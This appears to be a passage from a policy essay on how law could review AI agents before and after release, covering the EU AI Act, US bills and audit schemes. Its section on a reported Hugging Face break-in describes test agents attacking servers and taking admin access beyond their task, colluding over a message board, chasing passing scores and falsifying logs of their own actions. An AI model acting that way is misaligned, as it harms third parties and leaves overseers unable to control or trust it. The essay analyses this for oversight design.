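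The size of the trials explains part of this. Downing and colleagues note that most of the trials that decide approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 patients has less than a 10% chance of including a single case. Regulators would need much larger trials to find such an effect before approval, and those would delay useful drugs.

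But only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. The rest were 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications, which mostly change how doctors use a drug and leave it on sale. This could mean approval had already kept out most of the drugs that nobody should take. It could also mean authorities find it hard to withdraw a product once people depend on it, as Henry and colleagues suggest. The study can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because it includes only drugs that the FDA approved. It also counts only problems the FDA noticed and announced, so it misses harms that nobody reported.

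In its data, drugs that the FDA approved close to the legal deadline later had safety events at nearly twice the rate of others, and drugs with accelerated approval had them at more than twice the rate. Yet drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest. These are correlations, and the FDA may have reviewed the easy cases fastest. A short review need not be careless, but a fixed deadline may push an authority into approving a doubtful product. The executive order avoids this problem only because it doesn't require a decision on day 30.

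A popular model reaches far more people in its first week than a drug trial does in six months, so its rare faults might be found sooner than a drug's, but only if someone collects the reports. The FDA could issue its 120 warnings and communications because it kept receiving information about the drugs after approving them.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four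 private code repositories. They also entered accounts on four other online services. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on the platform.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, through its AI-assisted monitoring, and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's internal systems led it to investigate. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and concluded that they were probably behind the attack, which it announced on 21 July.

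OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an evaluation of the same kind, and the staff on call advised them that they did not have to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. It made repairs and resumed the evaluations two days later.

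OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and were looking for another way to get a passing score. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records METR checked contained small falsifications.

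METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. METR says OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so the counts are approximate. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

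Two models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) dates the limited preview of Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, to 26 June. The general release followed on 9 July, one day before an agent found the Hugging Face credentials that other agents used in the attack. However, the copies of Sol in the test ran without the public version's filters. The other model, which did most of the damage, was an internal research prototype that, according to OpenAI (2026), "was never intended for public release".

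A duty that starts at release would not have covered that prototype. The executive order lets a developer ask about models still under development, but it counts its 30 days back from a planned release to partners. The Senate draft's power to block also concerns release. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill goes further, because it requires a developer to take part once it has taken steps to start a training run. If the prototype was large enough, and if a research model counts as "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", the Energy Department might therefore have tested it. But the bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so a bad result would not have stopped OpenAI from using the model internally.

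Sol differs because it had just been through a federal review. The officials may well have been right that the public could use Sol safely with its filters on, but they were reviewing the release, and the harm came from a test without those filters. Review before release can still be useful despite the break-in, because a released model reaches many people who might misuse it deliberately, while an internal one is available to a few employees.

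The break-in exposes a problem for any law that requires more testing. To find out whether a model can attack computer systems, testers have to let it try, preferably with its safeguards off. Requiring more testing will lead to more of these trials at more organisations, some with weaker security than OpenAI's. The law should therefore also set rules for how the tests are run.

### Starting the duty before release

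Drug law already has such a rule. A company that wants to try a new drug on people must first send its plan to the FDA, which can put the trial on hold within 30 days. The FDA judges whether the trial is safe enough to run, before anyone knows whether the drug works. This decision fits the Hugging Face case better than the later decision on whether the drug can be sold, which people usually have in mind when they compare AI with medicine.

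Legislators could start the duty at one of several points before release. Salvador's first approval comes before large-scale training, and therefore before any later use, but at that stage nobody can know how the model will behave. OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to Sol, so a threshold based on computing power would probably have treated the two alike. The prototype differed in its training, which had made it unusually persistent and able to work with other agents.

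A second option is to require approval before the developer uses a finished model internally. The trouble at OpenAI began earlier, during a training run, when an agent left a note on 12 May asking other agents for a missing file. The rule's drafters would have to specify whether "use" includes training, evaluation or only work for the company's staff. If it includes everything, the authority would have to approve a constant stream of experiments, including the safety tests it wants developers to run.

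The better option is to attach conditions to internal work without approving each experiment. A rule could require the developer to isolate and monitor a model in training from the moment it can use tools, and to stop the run when certain alerts go off. The evidence for this comes mostly from OpenAI. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of the agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its staff's coding agents this way, but not these evaluations. The estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI was checking its monitors against an incident it already understood.

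OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But OpenAI sets these rules itself and can relax them when they slow its research. A statute could set minimum requirements and let an inspector check compliance later, which would be much cheaper than requiring prior approval.

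Reporting is the lightest of these duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but does not make them wait for approval. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log cases of agent misbehaviour and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. If OpenAI had been obliged to report the administrator-level compromise it found on 5 July, an outsider could have asked why the evaluations were starting again on 7 July. However, an authority might not have understood the report in two days, since OpenAI's own leaders did not yet understand what the message board meant.

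### What a test of the model cannot show about the agent

The OpenAI investigation also compared a model on its own with the same model inside a product. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the infrastructure around it during this kind of evaluation. Adding the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product could cut that rate by a factor of more than 100, which OpenAI gives as a best case. OpenAI does not publish the underlying rates, but if the model on its own misbehaved in 10% of runs, for example, the same model inside the product might do so in fewer than 0.1%.

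A reviewer who sees only the first number would overestimate the danger of ChatGPT, while seeing only the second would lead them to underestimate the danger of an agent that another firm builds on the same model with weaker instructions and no monitoring. Testing the model with its safeguards off gives a rough idea of the worst such an agent could do, but it is a poor guide to what any particular agent will do, as the Anthropic vending business suggested on a much smaller scale.

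Much of the risk also comes from what the provider or deployer adds, such as the operations agent's permissions. How unfair a recruitment agent is depends partly on the job description and the applicants. A refund agent may apply the retailer's policy perfectly and still refuse valid claims because the policy is out of date. These faults do not exist when the developer tests the model, so estimating how often they occur requires testing the finished product.

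Tests that examine one agent at a time can miss what many agents do together. METR found that the agents in July reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. OpenAI found that agents adopted goals from one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. If a company runs hundreds of copies of an operations agent with shared files, a test of a single copy does not cover those conditions. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

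A review before release is therefore most useful for abilities that every copy of the model has, such as skill at breaking into computers or knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. Few retailers could test for these abilities, and it would be wasteful for each to try. The developer or an authority can test once and share the results. The retailer would then know what its refund agent could do if the limits around it failed, but it would still have to test those limits.

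## Certifying or registering an agent, and reviewing it again after changes

The provider that builds an agent on a model is the first firm able to test the model, tools, permissions and instructions together. Legislators can require a check at this point, before the agent goes on sale. The EU AI Act does so for uses it classes as high-risk. A US Senate bill has a much lighter requirement, under which the providers of some consumer agents would have to register. Either check covers the agent only as it is at the time, and providers change their agents constantly, so legislators also have to decide which changes require a new check.

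### The EU AI Act's route to market

If a software company builds the recruitment agent and sells it to employers, the AI Act requires the company to do five things before the first sale.

1. **State the intended purpose.** This is the use the company means the agent to have, as it appears in the instructions, the sales material and the technical documentation.
2. **Classify the agent.** The company compares that purpose with a list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, which includes education, employment, credit, law enforcement and border control. Screening CVs and ranking candidates are on the list. A separate route covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.
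3. **Meet the requirements.** They concern risk management, data, documentation, logs, instructions for employers, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The company also needs a quality management system.
4. **Carry out a conformity assessment.** Someone compares the agent and the paperwork with those requirements.
5. **Declare and register.** The company signs a declaration, adds the CE mark, enters the agent in an EU database and starts selling.

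For most listed uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself by examining its own quality system and documents. No authority has to see the result before the sale. The European Union's July 2026 amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, confirms that among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can require an outside assessor. The amendment also sets out codes for the technologies an assessor is competent to judge, including one that mentions "Agentic AI". An assessor with that code would still have no role in the sale of the recruitment agent.

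Under self-assessment, the rule applies before release, but outside review may happen only when an authority requests the file, perhaps after a complaint. Self-assessment can still change what a company does, because the company signs a document that an authority can later show to be false. As with any penalty, the threat is weakest for a firm with few assets.

None of these duties applies yet. The Omnibus moved the start date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market by the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, even if the provider keeps selling new copies. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that launches a recruitment agent in November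 2027 could sell it for years without an assessment, and would have a reason to avoid significant changes to a mediocre design. Most agents change too often for the exemption to last long, but the company is the first to decide whether a change is significant.

The missing standards matter because the Act's requirements are general. A provider must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, and a standard would specify how to measure it. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one written at the Commission's request and published in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the requirement. According to Nannini and colleagues, by January 2026 the draft on quality management had completed its public enquiry, but those on risk management, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, data and bias were still working drafts. The European standards bodies were aiming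 to finish by the end of 2026, and planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote at the enquiry stage. The Future Society, a think tank, concluded in a report cited by Nannini and colleagues that the standards would probably not fully cover the risks from agents.

### What the list of uses misses

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model as "sufficient to cover AI agents". It adds that the Commission's thinking on agents is "only preliminary at this stage".

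But the Act can cover an agent without requiring anyone to assess it. All three example agents are AI systems, but usually only the recruitment agent is high-risk. The refund agent pays out money 10,000 times a day, yet the retailer mainly has to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI and comply with data protection law. The agent would become high-risk if the retailer also used it to assess whether customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, because the Act lists credit assessment as a high-risk use. The operations agent is not high-risk either, unless it serves as a safety component in something like a power grid. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft cybersecurity standard identifies open-ended code execution as a risk. The operations agent does this routinely, but the standard supports requirements that apply only to high-risk systems.

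The earlier comparison of prior review with liability supports including the recruitment agent on the list and makes it reasonable to leave out the refund agent. The serious omission is the operations agent, whose worst failure could cost more than its owner can pay. A trigger based on the field of use can miss this risk, because "software maintenance" covers both an agent that can only read log files and one that can delete the customer database.

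A trigger based on what an agent can do would work better here. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's basic task is to make a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This is advice on complying with current law, but a legislator could use the same inventory to decide which agents need an assessment. The law might require one for any agent that can delete customers' data along with the backups, or pay out more than a set sum each day. This trigger would cover some harmless agents, and it would need a rule against splitting permissions among several agents so that none of them requires an assessment.

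### Stating a purpose for a general agent

The Act's process starts from an agent's intended purpose. This is easy to state for a recruitment agent but hard for an agent sold to do "office work", because one customer may use it to summarise invoices and another to rank applicants.

The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the guidelines classify a system by its intended purpose, so a system whose purpose matches no listed use is not high-risk. The provider has to classify the system before selling it, and a system sold for a listed use is high-risk even if nobody has used it that way yet. It remains high-risk even if a person approves its results.

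This test works poorly for a claim as broad as "office work", whichever way the claim is read. If office work includes hiring, nearly every general agent is high-risk, and by the same logic its provider might have to assess it for schools and courts too. If office work excludes hiring, a provider can avoid the whole procedure by never mentioning it, even when the provider knows that many customers will use the agent to hire. The Act's definition helps a little because it counts sales material, so a provider whose brochure shows the agent sorting CVs would find it hard to rely on a disclaimer in the manual.

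When a customer puts a general agent to a listed high-risk use that the provider did not intend, the Act treats the customer as the provider. For example, a firm with ten employees that tells its office agent to rank job applicants becomes responsible for the documentation, risk management and conformity assessment. The original provider must then help, which under the Act as amended in July includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for tests. But it does not have to help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service is probably enough, and the customer would then have to do the assessment without the provider's help, despite knowing less about how the agent works.

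The draft guidelines are firmer about systems made of several parts. As Arthur Cox explains, they would treat combined systems, including linked agents, as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. This test would apply even if a company split the recruitment agent into one program that reads CVs, another that scores them and a third that writes to applicants, and argued that none of them selects anybody. A similar test could work for permissions.

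Drafters could address general agents directly by requiring the provider either to assess the agent for a listed use or to block that use as far as is practical, for instance by having the agent refuse to rank job applicants. Blocking would be imperfect, because a customer could call the applicants "profiles" and ask again, but it would require more of the provider than a disclaimer does.

### What a passed test shows

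Whoever assesses the agent has to judge it from a limited number of trials. Suppose the provider of the refund agent runs it on 3,000 test complaints and finds no serious error, such as a refund paid to the wrong person. If the agent's true rate of serious errors were *p*, the chance of 3,000 clean trials would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The provider can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. At 10,000 refunds a day, the agent could still make up to about 10 serious errors a day, or about 3,650 a year.

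Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives a quick estimate of this limit. Lowering it to one error a day would take about 30,000 clean trials. If the provider finds one error in 3,000 trials, the limit rises to about 16 errors a day.

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. But the test does not reliably distinguish a safe agent from a moderately bad one. An agent that makes serious errors at a rate of 0.02%, or two a day, would have a 55% chance of completing 3,000 trials without one.

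This assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose gifts returned by someone other than the buyer make up 1% of the test complaints, or 30 trials, but 10% of the real ones after Christmas, or 1,000 a day. Thirty trials without a serious error only rule out error rates above about 10%, so gift returns alone could produce around 95 serious errors a day without contradicting the test. The trials must also be independent. Three thousand rewordings of 300 complaints provide little more evidence than 300 trials. Some customers will also learn which wording gets a refund and tell others, and a sample of last year's complaints can't represent that. Summer Yue's test had a similar problem, because the test inbox was much smaller than the real one.

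If the operations agent makes 200 changes a day to live servers, the same 0.1% limit would allow one serious error every five days, and one may be enough to ruin the company. Taking away the agent's permission to delete backups is probably a better use of money than another 3,000 trials. For the recruitment agent, the provider has to look for differences between groups. Suppose the agent shortlists 30% of men but only 25% of equally qualified women. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the provider needs about 1,250 test CVs from men and as many from women. It needs fewer if it submits each CV twice and changes only the name.

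A law that requires "testing" without saying how much could let a provider pass with 50 trials, even though the refund agent could still make almost 600 serious errors a day. Drafters could instead set the highest error rate they will accept and use it to calculate how many trials to require.

### Registration as a lighter check

Registration requires much less of a provider than certification does. The provider gives its name to the authority and may also promise to follow certain rules, but it need not prove that the agent works. The authority can later remove the provider from the register.

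The AI Act already uses registration in this way. A provider whose system has a listed use may skip the conformity assessment if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task, but it must still register the system. The Omnibus shortened the public entry, which no longer has to summarise the provider's reasons. The provider must keep its written assessment and produce it if an authority asks. The recruitment agent could not use this exemption, because the exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

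Senator Warner's discussion draft of June 2026, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, relies more heavily on a register. It covers agents that shop, post or manage accounts for a consumer on large online platforms, defined as those with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. Platforms would have to give these agents access. In return, an agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection authority, before the agent used a platform's interface. A person who runs an agent only for themselves would count as a provider and have to register.

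*AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, an explanation from Warner's office, justifies checking agents before they get access by pointing to "This Is Your Digital Life", the app connected with the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which presented itself as a harmless quiz and harvested Facebook users' data. Removing such an app does not recover the data it has already taken, so the case for a check before access is sound, but it is unclear whether the draft bill requires one. The FTC may let providers register by self-attestation, and the FTC or a certifier then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft does not state whether the agent must wait for the evaluation, though one more clause would settle this. If the agent need not wait, a dishonest provider could collect data for almost six months with only its own attestation. Warner's office expects certifiers to "accelerate pre-vetting",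 which suggests that it wants the evaluation to come first.

A registered agent would have to protect its user's data, and could not use the data for advertising or benefit itself at the user's expense. It would also have to follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, act with ordinary care, and keep real-time records of what it does. It could not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's express permission. Users could not waive these duties. The FTC could recognise independent certifiers, which would publish their own standards and assess agents periodically. Certification would create a presumption of compliance that the FTC could rebut. A certifier could not get most of its revenue from any single provider or platform, though it could still depend financially on agent providers as a group.

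The June draft's grounds for removal are unclear. One clause requires the FTC to make rules for removing a provider whose agent has violated the duties, which seems to mean that one violation is enough. A later clause attributes an agent's violations to its provider, for the purpose of removal, when there is a "pattern or practice" of them. By the arithmetic above, a good agent with millions of users will violate a duty somewhere every day, so only the pattern-or-practice test is workable for ordinary mistakes. A single violation should be enough to remove a provider that sells its users' data. Platforms could also block an agent if its provider is unregistered, if it repeatedly facilitates fraud or if the user has withdrawn consent. They could refuse an agent that fails their security standards, subject to an appeal to the FTC.

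Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, three weeks after publishing the draft, and the Senate's record shows it was referred to the Commerce Committee the same day. Like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it, the introduced bill has the same main parts as the draft: registration before access, duties that users cannot waive, certifiers whose approval creates a rebuttable presumption, removal by the FTC, and penalties that can be counted separately for each affected user. The firm notes that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an authenticated agent does something its user never authorised.

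None of the three example agents would normally have to register, because they work for businesses, but they might well deal with agents that do, such as when a shopper's registered agent demands a refund from a large retailer's unregistered one. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, has proposed a broader scheme of registration and identification for autonomous agents. Similarly, a business has to register so that the people it deals with know who is responsible for it. Registered identities would help most where victims cannot trace the harm to its source, which is one of the reasons Shavell gives for liability failing. They would not help when a firm can be found but cannot pay. A register also needs someone to turn away unregistered agents, and Warner's bill gives that job to the platforms.

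### Which changes need a new review

The registration clause in Warner's June draft does not require providers to register again when an agent changes. It registers the provider, which remains the same company when it replaces the model. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Only high-risk systems need the first assessment, so of the three agents, this rule applies only to the recruitment agent.

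| What changes | Example | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The company moves to a newer language model | Probably, if rankings change enough to affect accuracy or fairness |
| Tool | The agent can now look up applicants on social media | Probably, because the ranking uses data that nobody assessed |
| Permission | The agent may send rejections without a recruiter's approval | Probably, because human oversight is weaker |
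| Memory | The agent remembers whom recruiters hired and favours similar people | Unclear, because nobody decided on a change |
| Instruction | An employer adds "prefer candidates without career gaps" | Depends on whether the assessment allowed for employers' own criteria |

Whether a change affects compliance depends as much on the specific change as on its type. Adding a calendar tool for booking interviews or instructing the agent to write politer letters would hardly affect compliance. A law that required a new assessment for every new tool would waste a lot of money.

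When the model changes, the company has to repeat its tests to learn whether the change affects compliance, and that is much of the work of a new assessment. If the developer updates a hosted model without renaming it, the company may not know that the model has changed. The amended Act requires a provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information the provider needs. Advance notice of model updates is an obvious thing to include.

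The employer, not the company that assessed the agent, added the instruction about career gaps, which could lower the ranking of many women who took time off to raise children. If the instruction counts as a substantial modification, the employer becomes the provider and has to do the new assessment, probably without realising it. The company could prevent this by stating in the first assessment that employers may add any criteria they like, since the change would then arguably be foreseen, even though nobody had tested it. A better rule would treat a change as foreseen only if the provider had tested it or had set limits within which the agent still complied.

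Small changes can also add up. Ten updates that each cut the share of women shortlisted by half a percentage point would lower it from 30% to 25%, though no single update looks substantial. The provider should therefore compare each new version with the one it originally assessed, as well as with the previous version.

Memory is the hardest of the five because the agent's behaviour can change without the provider changing anything. Nannini and colleagues call this runtime behavioural drift. The AI Act's definition of an AI system expressly allows for adaptation after deployment, so drift is not unlawful in itself, but it is hard to say when expected adaptation becomes a substantial modification. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements of the AI Act". A provider that cannot trace how its agent has changed cannot show that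 an earlier assessment still applies.

This is a legal argument, not a finding about how much agents drift in practice. It also depends on the drift being "untraceable". A provider can save a copy of the agent's memory every week, run the same test CVs through each copy and compare the rankings. If the shortlists start to favour one group, it can restore an earlier copy. Drift would still occur, but the provider could show when it began and how large it was. The conclusion is most serious for agents whose memory belongs to the customer, or whose tasks vary too much for a fixed set of tests to represent them. For a recruitment agent, the simplest solution may be to stop it from learning from past hires.

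### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer of a medical device with AI software can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA along with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their likely effect on the device's benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Congress wrote the FDA's power to accept these plans into law in December 2022.

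For the recruitment agent, a plan might let the company adopt newer versions of the same language model on two conditions. On 2,500 test CVs, the agent would have to shortlist equally qualified men and women at rates that differ by no more than a stated margin, and agree with experienced recruiters at least as often as before. If a version failed either test, the company would keep the old one. The company would still review each version before adopting it, but could finish in days because the criteria for passing would already be settled.

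The AI Act allows something similar. A change that the provider planned in the first assessment is not a substantial modification. This expressly covers systems that keep learning after sale, provided the technical documentation describes the changes. The important difference is that the FDA reviews a device maker's plan and can reject it, while the recruitment company would approve its own plan. An authority without the staff to assess every agent might still manage to read the plans, since a plan is much shorter than a full technical file.

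Plans work best for a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and the FDA recommends limiting them to such changes. A manufacturer cannot use a plan to give the device a new purpose, and changing the plan itself usually requires a new review. These limits will constrain an agent's provider more than a device maker, because the provider can plan for the next version of a model but not for every tool that customers will want to connect next year. A provider that rents its model from a developer may also lose its fallback, because it can keep the old version only as long as the developer offers it.

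Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a biased version will pass by luck. Suppose each biased version has a 20% chance of passing the fairness test. If the company tries five such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 67%. The plan should therefore require the company to record every attempt, including failures, and to use fresh CVs after a failure.

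A plan that listed the operations agent's future tasks would be out of date within a week, so it could list permissions instead. The software company might be free to change the model and instructions after rerunning its tests, but need a separate review before giving the agent any new power to delete data or alter backups. The company would then reserve its most careful review for the rare changes that increase the worst possible damage, without delaying routine updates.

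## Auditing agents against standards

A change control plan protects people only if the company runs the tests in it and records the failures. The recruitment company can say that it does, but the employers who buy its agent cannot check this themselves. They can ask for an audit, in which someone outside the team that built the agent compares the company's practices with a written standard and signs an opinion. Buyers have long relied on such opinions in accounting and information security, but two opinions with nearly the same wording can cover very different things.

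### What an audit opinion covers

The retailer requires a clerk to approve every refund above $500. An auditor examining the retailer's procedures checks that this rule is written down and that someone is responsible for it. An auditor examining the system at one date sends a $501 test refund through the payment software on 1 June to see whether it stops. An auditor examining operation over a period looks for a clerk's approval on each refund above $500 paid from January to June. Similarly, accountants who report on the controls of service companies issue "Type 1" reports, which cover the design of the controls at a date, and "Type 2" reports, which also cover whether the controls worked over a period.

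If somebody switched the hold off for three weeks in March to clear a backlog, only the audit of the whole period is likely to reveal it, and that audit usually relies on a sample. Suppose 100 refunds a day exceed $500, and the auditor picks 60 of them at random from the half-year. The sample would almost certainly include some from those three weeks, but if the hold had been off for only one day, the sample would miss that day about 72% of the time. Even if all 60 have approvals, up to 5% of large refunds, or five a day, could still have gone out without one.

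None of these auditors asks whether $500 is a sensible limit, because the standard they apply is the retailer's own rule.

### What the current schemes examine, and how often

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main standard for certifying how a company handles AI. It requires a management system, meaning a policy, named responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and a way to correct faults. A certification body audits the company in two stages, returns at least once a year for a smaller surveillance audit, and repeats the full audit every three years. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies.

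An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is an opinion on a company's procedures. The auditors look at individual AI systems as examples, but they do not certify that any of them works. The company also proposes the scope, so a retailer could hold a certificate that covers its product recommendations and leaves out its refund agent. Auditors visit yearly, and an operations agent that makes 200 changes a day would make 73,000 between visits. In Europe, the certificate does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because that presumption depends on separate draft standards for the law.

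The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework groups a company's work on AI risk into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lets the company decide how far to go with each. NIST does not certify companies against the framework or set how often they should be checked. A company that describes itself as "aligned with" the framework has often only compared its own practices with the document.

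NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation opened an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, mainly on agents' security, identity and how they work with other systems. NIST has also sorted the monitoring of deployed AI into six categories: whether the system still does its job, whether the surrounding infrastructure works, how people use its output, security, legal compliance and effects on society. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) adopts these categories for audits. The list helps an auditor notice what a test has left out, but it doesn't define what counts as passing.

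Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, first published in January 2026, is closer to what a deployer needs. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data before launch, decide which actions need a person's approval, test the whole agent, release it gradually and keep monitoring it. It also recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works. These would suit the retailer, whose clerk may be approving everything by June. But the framework is voluntary and doesn't provide certification.

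Two American initiatives from September 2026 could lead to firmer standards. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* describes one of them, the Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler. NIST would have a year from enactment to publish standards on evaluating agents, verifying what they do on an organisation's systems and producing tamper-proof logs. Organisations would also keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of their agents. The standards would stay voluntary for most organisations, such as a private retailer with no federal contracts, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them and have federal civilian agencies apply them. The bill faces the same January deadline as the others.

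On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training as well as in use.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes what it finds.
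3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

Banks use much the same arrangement, and it is a good one in principle, but the accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A signatory that dropped its external auditor would break a public promise, but the accord gives no authority the power to make it reinstate the auditor. The accord also covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, so it does not apply to the retailer.

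| Scheme | What it concerns | Who checks | How often | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's procedures | A certification body that the company pays | At least yearly, in full every three years | Voluntary, though customers may insist |
| NIST framework | The company's work on AI risk | Usually the company | No set interval | Voluntary |
| Singapore's framework | An organisation's agents and their limits | The organisation | Before launch and during use | Voluntary |
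| Stop Rogue AI Act | Agents on an organisation's systems | Not reported | Continuous inventory and verification | Voluntary for most; pressure on federal contractors |
| White House accord | Controls at frontier AI companies | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | Not reported | A public promise |

### The case against the yearly audit

*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) argues that audits at a single point in time cannot keep up with agents. Companies create agents quickly, run them briefly and connect them to many tools, so each one would in effect need its own review. There are too few auditors for that, and too little evidence in a form they can use. The paper points to cybersecurity, where companies moved from periodic checklists to "posture management", which means continuously checking whether their defences are working.

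An agent can also get worse when nobody changes it. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, describe the legal department of a large aerospace company, where staff without engineering training had built an agent that came to handle sensitive work. When someone asked how the department would find out if the agent stopped working correctly, and who would be alerted, nobody knew. A document index may go stale or a permission expire, and the agent will often keep producing plausible output.

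These arguments are much stronger against yearly audits of an agent's behaviour than against yearly audits of procedures. An auditor can usefully check once a year whether the legal department has named an owner for each agent, because the answer changes slowly. But buyers are misled if they read a certificate about procedures as evidence of how the agent is behaving this week.

### What the prototypes measured

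Levy and Berger's alternative is a "readiness contract", a list of conditions that an agent must meet before anyone relies on it. For an agent that extracts information from technical documents, the contract might require reachable source documents, current search results, working tools, output with every required field, and an owner for the agent. Software tests these conditions on a schedule and after relevant changes, and reports any failure to the owner. For important agents, it may also restrict use until someone fixes the fault.

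Levy and Berger built a prototype auditor as a custom version of ChatGPT and tested it on six scenarios. Four contained a definite fault, such as a missing document or an agent with no owner. In the other two, the evidence was inconclusive and the correct answer was "unknown". The prototype gave the expected answer in all six. It is useful that it can answer "unknown", since a tool that guesses would be worse than none. But Levy and Berger wrote both the scenarios and the expected answers, and the prototype runs continuously only if someone connects it to a scheduler. They did not measure what share of real faults it would find, how often it would raise false alarms or how quickly anyone would recover.

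Whether such a system is usable could depend on how many false alarms it raises. Levy and Berger list nine classes of failure. A company that checked 100 agents for each class every hour would run 21,600 checks a day. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, its staff would receive 216 false alarms a day and soon stop reading the alerts.

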